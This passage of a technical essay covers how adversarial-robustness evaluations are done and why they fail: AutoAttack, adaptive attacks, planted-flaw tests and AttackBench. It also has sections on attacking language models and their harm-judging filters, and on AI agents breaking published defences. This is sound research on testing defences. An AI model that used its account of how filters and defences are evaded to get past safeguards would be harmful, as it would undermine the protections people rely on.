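Every attack except APGD with DLR fails badly on at least one of these networks. FAB did not lower the accuracy of the k-winners-take-all network at all, which is also 79.28% on clean inputs. For the network in the second row, almost every entry of the gradient of the ordinary loss was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant made PGD much more effective.

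Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 networks without random components, from papers at leading conferences. They found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one network. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The exception differed by only 0.03 points, and its designers had used PGD with 180 restarts. Croce and Hein also tested nine randomised defences, averaging 20 gradients at each APGD step. Robust accuracy fell for all nine, and by more than 10 points for seven.

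A lower figure from AutoAttack shows that the original attack was too weak, but AutoAttack may have missed violations too. Certificates limit how many it could have missed. The network in the table's last row has a proved robust accuracy of 93.32%, so AutoAttack overestimated its true robust accuracy by at most 0.64 points. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, lists a CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of 32.24% proved and 32.64% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack did very well on both networks, but they were trained for certification, and other networks may be harder to attack.

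### Attacks designed for one defence

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. No fixed set of attacks can cover every defence, so evaluators also need adaptive attacks. Athalye and colleagues require the attacker to design the attack after the defence is complete. If the designers then change the defence, the attacker has to adapt the attack again. Otherwise the defence can overfit to one attack, as a model can overfit to its test data.

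By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive evaluation, compared with about a third in 2018. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them, although most had such an evaluation. Designers had often tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting the attack. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original evaluations and used only well-known tools.

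Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so their result doesn't measure how often defences fail in general. It does show that describing an attack as adaptive is weak evidence that the attack is strong. Designers also have little reason to keep attacking their own defence once it appears to work.

Stronger attacks repeatedly lowered the estimated robust accuracy of k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input switch values on and off, so the gradient becomes useless. The designers reported 52.4% robust accuracy, and AutoAttack lowered the estimate to 18.50%. RobustBench now lists 7.40%, obtained with 30 restarts of Square Attack and one of APGD. On a different network with the same defence, the adaptive attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced robust accuracy to 0.16%.

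### The leaderboard in 2026

In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench had 73.71% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 and 93.68% clean accuracy. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues was listed at 44.04% robust accuracy. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, was 42.66%. The newest CIFAR-10 entries were from 2024, so the list may omit better networks.

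RobustBench publishes the best known robust accuracy next to AutoAttack's figure and invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks. The two figures are usually almost the same but differ for MeanSparse, a step added to a trained network that removes small variations in its internal values. The adaptive attack uses BPDA to get a useful gradient through MeanSparse.

| Original network | AutoAttack, without MeanSparse | AutoAttack, with MeanSparse | Adapted attack, with MeanSparse |
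|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Judged by AutoAttack alone, MeanSparse appears to improve each network by one to two points. Under the adapted attack, each network does slightly worse with MeanSparse than without it. Even a strong standard test can therefore show a small improvement when the defense has made the network slightly worse.

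### Planting a known flaw

Researchers can measure an attack's power by planting a flaw in a network and checking whether the attack finds it. The test in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* keeps every layer of the network except the last. It makes randomly changed copies of an image, some well within the limit ε and some exactly at the limit, then trains a new last layer to label the original image and the first group 0 and the second group 1. If the new layer separates the groups perfectly, every image in the second group is an adversarial example, so an attack that finds none is too weak.

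The test also runs a random search with about as many queries as the attack uses. If random search does equally well, the planted flaw is too easy to find, so the attack's success means little. The suggested pass mark is for the attack to succeed on 95% of images.

The researchers applied the test to 13 flawed published evaluations, and it caught 11 of them. One attack found the planted example only 4% of the time because a coding error let some of the network's internal statistics keep changing during the attack. After the researchers fixed the error and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted example. It also lowered the real network's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

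Another defence included a detector that rejects suspicious images, but the original attack ignored it. An attack that accounted for the detector passed the test almost perfectly and lowered accuracy from 99% to below 12%. Nobody had independently re-tested either defence before, so the test exposed new weaknesses as well as known ones.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. One attacked predicted labels instead of true ones, which made no difference because the modified network classifies every original image correctly. In the other, random search found more than 75% of the planted examples, so the test was too easy. Passing shows that an attack can find one type of flaw through the network's own layers, but a real flaw may be harder to find.

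An attack that fails the test can still be useful. Four improved attacks failed it even though they had greatly lowered the accuracy of the real defences.

### Comparing attacks and their code

Implementations of the same attack can differ greatly in how well they work. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, with a limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It scored them against the smallest successful change that any attack had found for each image. An attack that always matched this would score 100%.

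Under a max-norm limit on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 97.5% and FGSM 62.9%. No attack reached 100%, which supports combining several. The benchmark measures attacks only against one another, so it can't detect a flaw that they all miss.

The choice of software mattered about as much as the choice of attack. When the limit applied to the sum of the absolute changes, the original APGD code scored 90.9%, while the version in the popular library ART scored 26%. ART's version restarted five times by default and used up its allotted computation before it could look for smaller changes. The original code did badly in other settings, such as ImageNet under a max-norm limit, where it scored 39.1% and another library's version scored 97%. Those two versions used different loss functions by default.

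Cinà and colleagues also found coding errors that made some attacks crash. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench as a continuously updated leaderboard, which evaluators can use to choose an implementation. An auditor who reports only "we used PGD" therefore leaves out information that can greatly change the result.

### Language models

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that robustness is harder to define, achieve and measure for large language models than for image classifiers, and their reasons affect all three premises.

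An image attack has a clear limit on how much it can change the input, such as 8/255 per pixel. Researchers usually set no limit when attacking a language model, because any text might make it produce something harmful. This leaves no well-defined set of inputs to search. The attack also has no exact objective, because harm has no formal definition. Attackers often maximise a substitute, such as the probability that the reply begins with words of agreement, but a reply can begin that way and still be harmless.

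Evaluators often use another language model to judge whether a reply is harmful. That judge can make mistakes or be vulnerable to attack itself. If a defence filters replies with a similar model, the filter and the judge may miss the same harmful replies, and the defence will look more effective than it is.

Gradient search is also weaker on language models than on image classifiers, because words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by small amounts. The gradient only indicates which words to try. Rando and colleagues describe the resulting search as close to random, and say that human experts still find worse failures than automated methods do. Later attacks have shown that some language-model defences were less robust than their original evaluations indicated. A failed gradient attack is therefore much weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier.

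Independent checks may also be rarer. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that adaptive attacks have bypassed over 50 published defences, but says this is unlikely to happen again with language models. Many researchers lack the resources or incentive to re-test other people's defences, because language models are expensive to run and current attacks are inefficient.

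### AI agents as attackers

AI agents could do some of the work of re-testing defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can produce adversarial examples when given the paper and code for an image defence. The benchmark has 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 simplified ones from a training course.

In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, one agent broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defences. Another broke 21% of the real defences. In the final version, several agents together broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences, and Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real defences. AI models have improved greatly since then, so agents could probably break more of both now.

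Some of the defences had published attacks, which an agent might have seen in training. But in the March experiments, giving the agent the attack paper did not significantly improve its success rate.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. The agents' results count against the strong form of that claim, though most of the real defences survived. An agent can also help get a defence's code running, which is necessary for re-testing it. Carlini and colleagues found 211 suitable papers with public code but could reproduce only 46, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions.

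If an agent fails to break a defence, the same three premises apply. The agent may have chosen a poor objective or made a coding error, so an auditor would have to check its attack like any other.

### A checklist for fairness attacks

For a test of ε-δ fairness, these checks would make a failed attack much better evidence:

1. Measure the fairness distance of every person the attack finds, after clipping and rounding. Try every value of the sensitive features directly.
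2. Search for both higher and lower scores. Follow the logit as well as the probability for a single network, and the averaged score for a Bayesian one.
3. Start from several random points among the people similar to x′. Increase the number of starts and steps until the largest difference stops growing.
4. Run a search without gradients from the same people, and keep the larger difference for each person.
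5. Plant a bias of known size and measure how often the attack finds it.
6. Run the attack on a small network that a certifier can handle, and compare the two bounds.

An auditor can adapt the image test to plant a bias. The auditor keeps the hidden layers unchanged and trains a new last layer to give one score to x′ and people very close to x′, and a clearly different score to a few people at the edge of the fairness limit. The new logits should be about as large as the original network's, because otherwise the new network may lack the saturation that hides flaws in the original. A small network may have too few neurons to separate the two groups, in which case the auditor has to try another person.

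The number of planted biases limits what the auditor can conclude when the attack finds them all. If it finds all of 20 biases planted independently for randomly chosen people, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that it finds at least 86% of biases of that type. To claim at least 95% with the same confidence, the auditor would need the attack to find all of 59 planted biases. This test doesn't cover other types of bias, and it covers only the inner problem. To test the outer problem too, the auditor can plant a bias that affects a small group and check whether the sample of starting people includes anyone from that group.

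Comparing an attack with a certificate also shows only how much the attack missed on the network tested. If the attack finds a difference of 0.09 on a small network and the certifier proves that no difference exceeds 0.10, the attack came within 0.01 of the largest difference. It may still miss a lot on a larger network, where gradients pass through more layers.

Published fairness tests have covered parts of this checklist. Wicker and colleagues ran PGD and a certifier on the same small network. Quan and colleagues compared gradient-based tools with one that uses no gradients. Monjezi and colleagues tried every combination of protected attributes. Fair-FGSM, as published by Doherty and colleagues, takes one step in one direction from one starting point, so a low δ from that attack alone satisfies little of the checklist.

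### Are weak tests still useful?

A tester with limited time does not need to meet these standards to look for flaws. A quick FGSM test is better than none for that purpose, because a valid violation counts even if a crude search found it.

A weak attack can also rank models correctly if it overestimates the robustness of each by about the same amount. In Croce and Hein's main comparison, APGD with the ordinary loss alone gives almost the same order as AutoAttack for the ten CIFAR-10 networks that did best under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. The only difference is in the order of two neighbours that AutoAttack separates by 0.13 points. Someone choosing among those ten could therefore use APGD alone, which takes less computation.

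But the same attack leaves another network at 89.48% accuracy, far above all ten, and AutoAttack reduces it to 0%. Bilateral adversarial training scored more than 11 points higher than PGD training in the original papers, but almost 15 points lower under AutoAttack. The ranking is unreliable when one of the models is harder to attack for reasons unrelated to its robustness, and a test that uses little compute doesn't reveal when this is the case.

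The same risk arises when a fairness test compares different kinds of model. Fair-FGSM may be a reasonable way to rank two ordinary networks of similar size, but using it to rank an ordinary network against a Bayesian one is riskier, because averaging over sampled networks may weaken the attack on only the Bayesian network.
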